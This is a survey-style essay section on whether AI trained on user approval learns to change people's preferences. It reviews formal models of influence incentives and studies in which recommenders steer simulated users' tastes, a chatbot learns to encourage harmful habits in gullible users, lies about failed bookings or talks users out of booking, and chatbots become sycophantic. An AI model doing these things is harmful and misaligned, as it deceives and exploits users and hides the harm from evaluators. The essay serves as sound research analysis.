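A designer can add θ to the ordinary model as one more feature of the world, but must still decide whose evaluation scores each step. Using whatever θ the person has at that moment is one such choice. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score a whole history of steps, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Designers can therefore apply the standard mathematics to any scoring rule, but they have to choose the rule themselves.

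In the model, a policy influences a person if it makes some sequence of evaluative states more or less likely than it would be if the AI did nothing. A person's evaluations would still change if the AI did nothing, because people get older, meet friends and become bored. A target creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy for that target influences the person. Neither definition requires intention, so side effects count too.

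A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by all the evaluations the person could come to have. The AI can follow a policy that is best by all of them, but if there isn't one, somebody has to choose between the evaluations.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The main example has a user called Bob and an AI with two actions. It can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Bob scores the two actions very differently depending on which outlook he has. (The scores for doing nothing come from the paper's appendix, which gives them for a second example with identical mathematics.)

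| AI's action | Score from original Bob | Score from converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Original Bob wants the AI never to show him this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the AI always to show it, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

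Suppose the target is the sum of Bob's scores, with each step scored according to his preferences at that step. The first showing gets −100 because Bob still has his original preferences. His preferences have changed by the second step, so every later showing gets +100. Doing nothing gets 10 per step.

| Horizon | Total for always showing | Total for always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −100 | 10 |
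| Two steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| Three steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

An AI that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone. An AI that plans three steps ahead converts him and keeps him converted, and no mixture of the two actions does better. The gap widens as the AI plans further ahead, reaching 800 against 100 at ten steps. By the end Bob is getting what he wants and would say so if asked, as long as the AI keeps supplying the content. Many people would find the AI's target of pleasing Bob at each moment of his life reasonable, but it produces a Huxleyan outcome for one person.

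A defender of that target could argue that the example uses the wrong scores. If conversion is really so bad, original Bob should have scored it at −1,000, or low enough to outweigh all the later pleasure. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the two could keep escalating forever. Their more serious objection is that adding the two Bobs' scores assumes a common scale, which nothing in the set-up guarantees.

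They also give an example in which the person's two selves agree and the AI overrides them both. The original self scores the AI doing nothing at 5 and influencing the person at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer the AI to do nothing by 5 points, but the influenced self scores each option 20 points higher. An AI that maximizes the running total will therefore influence the person at every step except the last. This is closer to soma than Bob's case is, because the AI gains only a person who is easier to please. Someone who takes the scores as measurements of happiness on a common scale could accept the result. It is hard to defend if the scores are taken as wishes, since the AI acts against a wish the person holds both before and after the change.

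### Why long horizons favour changing people

Carroll and colleagues generalize Bob's arithmetic in their Theorem 1. It covers a person with two possible evaluative states, who moves from the first to the second only if the AI takes a certain action. That action always causes the change, and the change cannot be undone. The theorem compares the best long-run average score per step that the AI can get while leaving the person unchanged, as judged by the unchanged person, with an average it can get after the change, as judged by the changed person. If the second average is higher, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes the person.

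This is because the AI loses points for the change only once but gains them at every later step. Converting Bob puts the AI 110 points behind on the first step (−100 instead of +10) and then gains it 90 points a step, so it is ahead by the third. If the gain were only 1 point a step, conversion would still score higher over any horizon of at least 112 steps. Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies to him.

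This strengthens the informal argument that a satisfaction-maximizing AI will change people wherever that is easier than satisfying them as they are. With a long enough horizon, changing them can be the best policy even if it is hard, slow and unpopular at first, provided the changed person scores even slightly higher for long enough afterwards. But the theorem doesn't specify how long is enough, and a real system may never find the best policy.

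Making the AI short-sighted would work for Bob, but it fails in another example, in which a recommender chooses between clickbait and ordinary news. Clickbait gets a higher score now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so later scores fall. An AI with a horizon of one step always serves clickbait to a user who is not yet disillusioned. An AI with a longer horizon would account for this drop and serve news, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also allow a recommender to learn how to form addictive habits, which takes many steps. In one artificial example in their appendix, influence is the better strategy at every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and at no others.

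It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, and its predictions are accurate, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session, even though it seems to plan only one step.

### Eight choices of whose evaluations count

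If changing the horizon isn't enough, designers can change whose evaluations they use. Carroll and colleagues adapted another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which distinguishes between options that Bob's case does not. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step.

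| Objective | Evaluations that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural-shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the AI | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
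| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, with a horizon of one step | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | One set that the designers pick | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy no worse than doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

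The real-time and final objectives most clearly permit a Huxleyan outcome. The final objective is worse because it leaves out the −100 from original Bob. Even over a single step, converting him scores 100 and not converting him scores 10. In Derek's case, the AI makes him a poet but stops just before the end, so that he has his old ambition back when he gives the final evaluation. This objective has a reasonable basis, since people often judge better in hindsight, but it fails when the AI can choose what kind of person will be looking back.

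These two objectives also resemble common practice. Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time objective to recommenders that plan ahead to get clicks, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They compare the final objective to chatbot training in which raters judge an answer after reading it. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, and the same chatbot training looks myopic if each whole answer counts as one step.

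Using initial evaluations protects original Bob, but it can also cause *preference lock-in*, which holds people to the evaluations they had when the AI learned them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work, its best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy content for ever. If he returned to his original outlook, the AI would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would go on encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because if the AI has kept him from changing, he will sincerely give the same answers. In the World State, an AI with this objective would help Mond preserve the preferences that citizens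 were conditioned to have.

Derek's case shows that an AI that judges by a person's initial preferences can still change him. Derek originally places a high value on being a poet, so the AI makes him one. Becoming a poet changes his evaluations, but the AI keeps encouraging him even after he comes to hate the life, because only his original scores count. The AI gains nothing from this change, which is a side effect of giving him what he asked for. The result is almost the reverse of *Brave New World*, since the AI fits the world to Derek's old wants and he ends up miserable. It isn't obviously a failure, because some people would choose an unhappy life as a poet over a contented one without poetry. Carroll and colleagues judge that leaving him alone is better, but say that readers may disagree with their verdicts.

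The natural-shifts objective is a compromise that scores each step by the evaluations the person would have reached without the AI, so people can outgrow their old opinions. But the AI has no reason to help anyone develop further than they would have without it, and if someone would have become addicted anyway, it serves the addict's evaluations. It also makes Derek a poet, because he would have kept his ambition if nobody had acted on it. Myopic evaluation also makes Derek a poet, and it locks Bob in if he starts out converted.

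The two most cautious objectives tend to end in inaction. Constrained real-time evaluation forbids any policy that alters how the person's evaluations develop, and in most of the examples the only policy left is to do nothing. ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is a little more flexible, allowing influence if every self the person could become rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other can improve on for one self without being worse for another. It works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so the AI may push towards either career. But ParetoUD usually fails because at least one possible self objects, and even selves that would exist only if the AI created them get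 a veto.

The remaining option is privileged evaluations, where the designers pick one set and use it throughout. The AI leaves Bob alone if they pick his original evaluations and converts him if they pick the ones he would hold after conversion. Proposals to use idealized preferences are of this type. The approach works only if the designers pick well, and acting on even a well-chosen set can lead the person away from it, as happens with Derek's original ambition.

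### What the mathematics leaves open

The second example applies Bob's numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can urge her to work out, which will make her energetic, or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores being urged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energetic Diana scores being urged at +100 and being left alone at −100. The transitions between states also match Bob's. Yet many people who would condemn the AI for converting Bob would think Diana's trainer did her a favour.

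If they are right, then no rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores, as all eight objectives do, can give the right answer in both cases. The difference between education and manipulation must depend on information that the model leaves out, such as whether Bob now believes falsehoods or whether Diana signed up for a trainer who nags. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but doubt that designers could list everything relevant in advance for a system that deals with millions of situations. Their model also has no direct way to express a wish about being changed, because Bob can score the AI's actions but not the move from one outlook to the other.

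Inaction is also hard to define, because a social media feed has to show posts in some order. Researchers who study the effects of feeds have compared them with the newest posts first, with random posts, with other recommenders and with no platform at all. A feed could count as influential by one of these standards and harmless by another. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as inaction and call this somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is even harder to define for a chatbot, because not replying to a question is itself unusual. The choice matters because the definition of influence and three of the eight objectives (natural-shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD) all refer to the inactive AI.

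The model also assumes that designers know every evaluative state a person could reach and how each action would move them between states. Nobody knows this about a real user. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict between selves remains even with perfect knowledge. The conclusion is still limited, because examples with invented scores can show that an objective sometimes fails but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a formula.

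### Removing the incentive instead of choosing the preferences

In an earlier proposal, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) argue that nobody should have to write down which preferences are desirable. They would instead train the AI so that it has no incentive to change people's preferences. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to score and easy to damage on purpose, and give a person's political beliefs as one example.

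The method starts from a causal diagram, with arrows running from the AI's action to the things it affects and from those things to its score. If a path runs from the action through the user's tastes to the score, then changing those tastes is one way to score higher, and the AI has an *instrumental control incentive* over them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers an informal test for this incentive: if the AI could set its effect on the user's tastes separately from all its other effects, would that choice matter to its score?

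A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate part. During training, developers score each action as if the user's tastes had developed the way they would under some default action. In Bob's case, they would score every showing with his original evaluations. Three showings would then total −300, against 30 for doing nothing, so the system would never have an incentive to convert him.

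Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the AI can push them into the river. An ordinary AI pushes the person in and earns 10. An AI with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its training scores the short path as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, the AI takes the short path. So it responds to changes in the delicate part without causing them for its own ends, much as a good shopkeeper stocks what customers have come to like.

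Developers need to estimate how the user's tastes would otherwise have developed. They can simulate a default policy they trust, apply a rule about how tastes usually drift, or assume that tastes stay as they are. None of these is easy to check, because no experiment can produce a user who has seen one set of recommendations but has the tastes another set would have given them. The method therefore has the same problem of defining inaction. It belongs with natural-shifts evaluation in Carroll and colleagues' classification, so it would also turn Derek into a poet.

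Even without an incentive to change people's preferences, an AI can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part, here people's preferences, is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, because users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations moved their tastes. The method works well against an AI that gains by changing people, but does much less about one that changes them by accident.

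### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some later work accepts that preferences change and tries to classify the changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and may ignore illegitimate ones. It suggests reweighting the feedback data to handle legitimate change and using noise-tolerant training methods to handle random fluctuation. Both remedies apply only after someone has decided which kind of change has occurred, which the paper says requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. Bob's and Diana's scores lack that information, and the proposal doesn't supply it.

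The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats change over time as one of the main challenges for alignment. It describes a framework for evaluating people's satisfaction over whole sequences of events instead of single outputs, and finds agreement in recent work that AI should adapt to gradual changes in norms and expectations. This adaptation helps prevent lock-in, but it doesn't prevent a Huxleyan outcome if the AI itself caused the changes.

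Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and add new parts to the dynamic-reward model. They separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, and the AI's individual actions from the design of the interface. They also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. The AI's aim is to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. Four of the limits bear directly on manipulation:

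- Bounded influence: the person's expected preferences may not move too far, or too fast, from where a chosen comparison policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences may not, on average, get worse.
- Reflective endorsement: the person must not be too dissatisfied when looking back on the whole process from its end.
- Inner coherence: the layers of preference may not conflict too much over time.

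A fifth requirement tells the AI to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

The rule about beliefs does part of what the earlier model couldn't. It can forbid conspiracy content, which presumably makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, and still allow urging Diana to exercise, which need not mislead her about anything. This is progress against manipulation that works through falsehood, but someone can come to prefer easy entertainment to difficult books without acquiring any false beliefs. The citizens of the World State, though misinformed about some things, make no factual error in loving country sports.

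Two of the other rules, endorsement and coherence, would permit Huxley's society. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final evaluative state, so it has the same weakness as the final objective, because converted Bob would look back with approval. An AI can meet the coherence rule by weakening a deep value that conflicts with a passing want. A Delta would also meet it, because conditioning makes a Delta's wants, identity and values fit together.

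The limit on influence therefore has to provide most of the protection. It compares E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], the average evaluative state at time *t* under the AI's policy, with E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], the average under the comparison policy π₀. The distance between the two must stay below one ceiling at every step, and the sum of the distances must stay below another. This would stop the AI from remaking someone quickly or completely. But comparing averages can miss large changes. If an AI had an even chance of driving a person to either of two opposite extremes, the average could stay in the middle and the policy would pass.

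Kanwal and Tran leave open the comparison policy, the size of the budget and the way to measure distance. They suggest that the comparison might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, so designers must choose what counts as inaction and defend that choice case by case. They also concede that comparing an AI with no intervention is suitable for preventing manipulation but not for helping people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Helping those people may require a large change in what they want, and the model does not specify which large changes are improvements.

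## Whether AI trained on approval learns to shape its users

Since 2020, researchers have trained AI systems on people's reactions, mostly simulated ones, to see whether the systems learn the kinds of influence that the formal models predict. An AI might learn to tell people what they like to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. It might learn to identify people who are easy to please and give them harmful answers. Or it might learn to change what people want, as a Huxleyan outcome requires. Companies have seen sycophancy in products with millions of users. Researchers have produced targeting of easily pleased people only with simulated users, and lasting changes in wants only in simulations where they wrote the rule for how wants change.

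### Recommenders and simulated tastes

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making its users more predictable, as Russell warned, instead of making better predictions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when this happens. Ordinary training often hides the incentive because it never connects a change in users with the higher score that follows. Krueger and his colleagues asked whether a different training method could expose the incentive without changing how the recommender was scored.

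In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. They set the agent to count only the current move, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, probably because copies that had cooperated on the previous move scored well and survived. Designers who make a system short-sighted to keep it from influencing users could therefore undo their work by selecting between versions of it. Companies do something similar when they try several versions on users and keep the one that performs best.

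The same training method, population-based training, had a similar effect in a toy news recommender. Each time the system showed simulated users an article, their interest in its topic rose, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. With this method, the recommender became accurate sooner and users' interests drifted faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a training method can increase it. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers also tried moving the systems between separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but worked poorly for news.

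Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, assumed a more specific way to influence people. Their recommender shows each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The simulation assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click their own side's, up to a 75% chance. This rule draws on research into polarization on social media but greatly simplifies it.

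The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out a user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which strengthened their left-wing tastes. It then showed them left-wing articles for the second half and got more clicks. It did the reverse to right-wing users. Under the rule, it could not influence centrists, so it mostly showed them centrist articles. A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Shaping users therefore added little reward even in this setting, but training repeatedly produced recommenders that did it.

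These users become more partisan, which differs from the contentment Huxley described. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) came closer to the novel in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, with a recommender that gains by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all the users near the same point. They borrowed an assumption from economics that people drift towards tastes they expect to be able to satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing tastes. They also made users in two regions of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender could engage them more.

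A recommender that planned ahead drove the users into one region. A short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same recommendations by three sets of tastes:

| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Users' starting tastes | Tastes users would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
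| Plans ahead, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender in the middle row did best when judged by its users' tastes at the time, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes those users started with. This is a small-scale version of what the World State achieves. Training on all three scores largely prevented this outcome but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up that would reward manipulation, and they say that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

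All three simulations assume that recommendations change tastes in a way a system can learn to use. They are good evidence that training can lead a system to use this effect if it exists, but no evidence that it exists in real people.

### A chatbot that learned whom to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replaced formulas for users' reactions with language models that played the users. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and about 128,000 opening situations written by another model. A second copy of Llama (or GPT-4o-mini, in one of the four settings) was told to take the user's point of view and rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth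 as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Claim that it made the booking, or hide the error in other ways |
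| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training when every simulated user rewarded them. That is implausible for therapy, because many people would thank a therapist for a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a majority who did not reward harmful encouragement and a minority who did. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described the minority as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage the minority's habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

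In one comparison, such users made up 10% of those the chatbot was trained on. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but warned him against a relapse when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

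The chatbot could learn which users were gullible without being told. In follow-up experiments, half the users were easy to please. When the notes on the two groups differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned which colour identified the easily pleased users, and learned this faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility. When the two groups began with identical information, it had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the easily pleased users and 20% of the others.

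Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They also improved the chatbot's results on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, because a chatbot that mistreats 2% of its users behaves normally with nearly everyone else. After training with that 2%, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on sycophancy and toxicity.

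Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini selected which ones to remove under four schemes, none of which was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

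This is the closest the experiments come to Mond's method, because someone who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to mind that the booking failed. Once the filter blocked the lie, changing what the user wanted became the better way to get a good rating. But Williams and colleagues recorded only what the chatbot said and how users rated it. They did not test whether users still wanted to travel. They call their general result *feedback gaming*, which means exploiting flaws in how people give ratings, and distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to people's preferences or values.

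They also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, it almost always defended its harmful advice as good for the user, much as Mond defends the World State. This is weak evidence of a motive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, and they had strongly pushed the chatbot to justify itself in their instructions.

The conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful. The experiments therefore don't test the theoretical prediction that a system has more incentive to influence its users when it plans further ahead.

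The simulated users are the largest weakness. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing went on to enjoy it. More generally, *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic, more relationship-seeking and more alike than real people, so training a chatbot on them may reward flattery more than training on humans would. Williams and colleagues reply that only a few real users need to give ratings of this kind, and their result with 2% of users supports this. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human approval led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. That is evidence that models can learn to deceive real people, but not that they learn to change what people want.

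### Ratings from real users

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict those hearts, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a new chatbot. They made three versions that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

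Users left hearts 9.7% more often when training gave the hearts a small weight, and 28% more often when it gave them a larger one. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users tend not to leave hearts on refusals, so the heart score sometimes penalized correct refusals. When training optimized too strongly for the heart score, the chatbot began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

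Because the versions differed only in that weight, the trial is good evidence that training on approval changes a chatbot's manner and that real users reward the change. The chatbot may have given some of them the cheerfulness they already wanted. It is harder to argue that the farewells served users. Neither result shows that users came to want anything new.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model is better known but harder to interpret. The company completed the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the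 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

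The company thus used approval both to train the model and to judge it in the trial, so it was likely to miss the fault that the new signal encouraged. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to that fault, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The post-mortem does not cover whether users' wants changed, and the full rollout lasted only a few days.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should do more to discourage flattery that people later regret than flattery they come to rely on.

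### Sycophancy in current models

Approval may still be a smaller cause of sycophancy than many researchers have assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. Developers first trained each model to predict text, then on examples of good answers (*instruction tuning*), and then on comparisons between answers (*preference training*). Two of the three models also had a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The table shows the average results for the three models.

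| Test of sycophancy | After text prediction | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. That training increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest later increases came after the stage that rewards checkable answers rather than approval, when one model's rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 82% to 94%.

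This is evidence against approval being the sole or main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out approval as a contributor. The models were small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used fixed pairs of answers instead of ongoing ratings from their users. Meta's trial showed that such ratings can change a chatbot that has already been through the earlier stages of training. Developers also choose the example answers for instruction tuning and sometimes have existing models write them, so a new model may inherit some sycophancy from models trained partly on approval. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should address sycophancy throughout training, starting with data selection.

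Scoring whole conversations instead of single answers does not solve the problem by itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot trained over several exchanges with simulated users, using a score that predicts people's preferences. The score kept rising, but the chatbot's results on a separate test, MindEval, improved and then declined. The chatbot learned some of the same tricks as one trained on single answers, such as stacking up questions and offering options. Adding penalties for these habits as they appeared seemed to help.

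Sycophancy is also a poor predictor of how often a model will manipulate someone. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation in frontier models varied widely with the scenario and the structure of the prompt. The most extreme rates occurred only when prompts explicitly permitted manipulation, which the instructions in ordinary products don't usually do. Verbal incentives in the prompt had no clear effect, but that is little evidence about training on approval, which changes the model itself instead of telling it that it will be rewarded.

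*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures people as well as models, tracking changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour in conversations about public policy, finance and health. A person's beliefs and behaviour can change while their underlying wants stay the same. For example, someone who buys a bad pension because of a false claim still wants a comfortable retirement.

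To show that an AI had learned to change wants, researchers would have to record what real people want, train a system on their ratings over many conversations, and compare these people with others who used a system without that training. None of these studies has done all of this. Williams and colleagues judged that repeatedly retraining their chatbot on real users would be very costly, and might be unethical in settings such as therapy.

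## Whether people influenced by AI become content

In *Brave New World*, soma feels good at the time, does no harm afterwards and leaves people with nothing to regret. Researchers have looked for the same effects in people who use AI, with mixed results. People enjoy chatbots that flatter or befriend them, and many want to keep using them. But most trials lasting several weeks found that people felt no better overall, and some found that they felt worse.

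A rating left at the end of a chat mostly records whether the person liked the conversation. Someone who liked it may still not want another, and wanting another doesn't mean they feel that their life is going well. They may also later regret what they did because of the conversation.

### Approval at the time

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. On seven-point scales, people whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of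 using it again 13% higher.

The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a single reply. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but flattery swayed both groups equally. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

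These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from people reacting to criticism. In the live conversations, nobody else had judged the disputes, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also measured the effects right after a single exchange. Even so, they show that people can prefer the AI that leaves them less inclined to mend a friendship, and a system trained on their ratings would learn to behave the same way.

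Many people still choose a flattering chatbot when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

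### Wanting more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured liking and wanting separately because they don't always change together. A gambler, for example, may feel a growing urge to play but enjoy it less each time. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

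| What the researchers measured | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
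| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, so the last two differences are close to zero. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than the cold ones just after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions, even though people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

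At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

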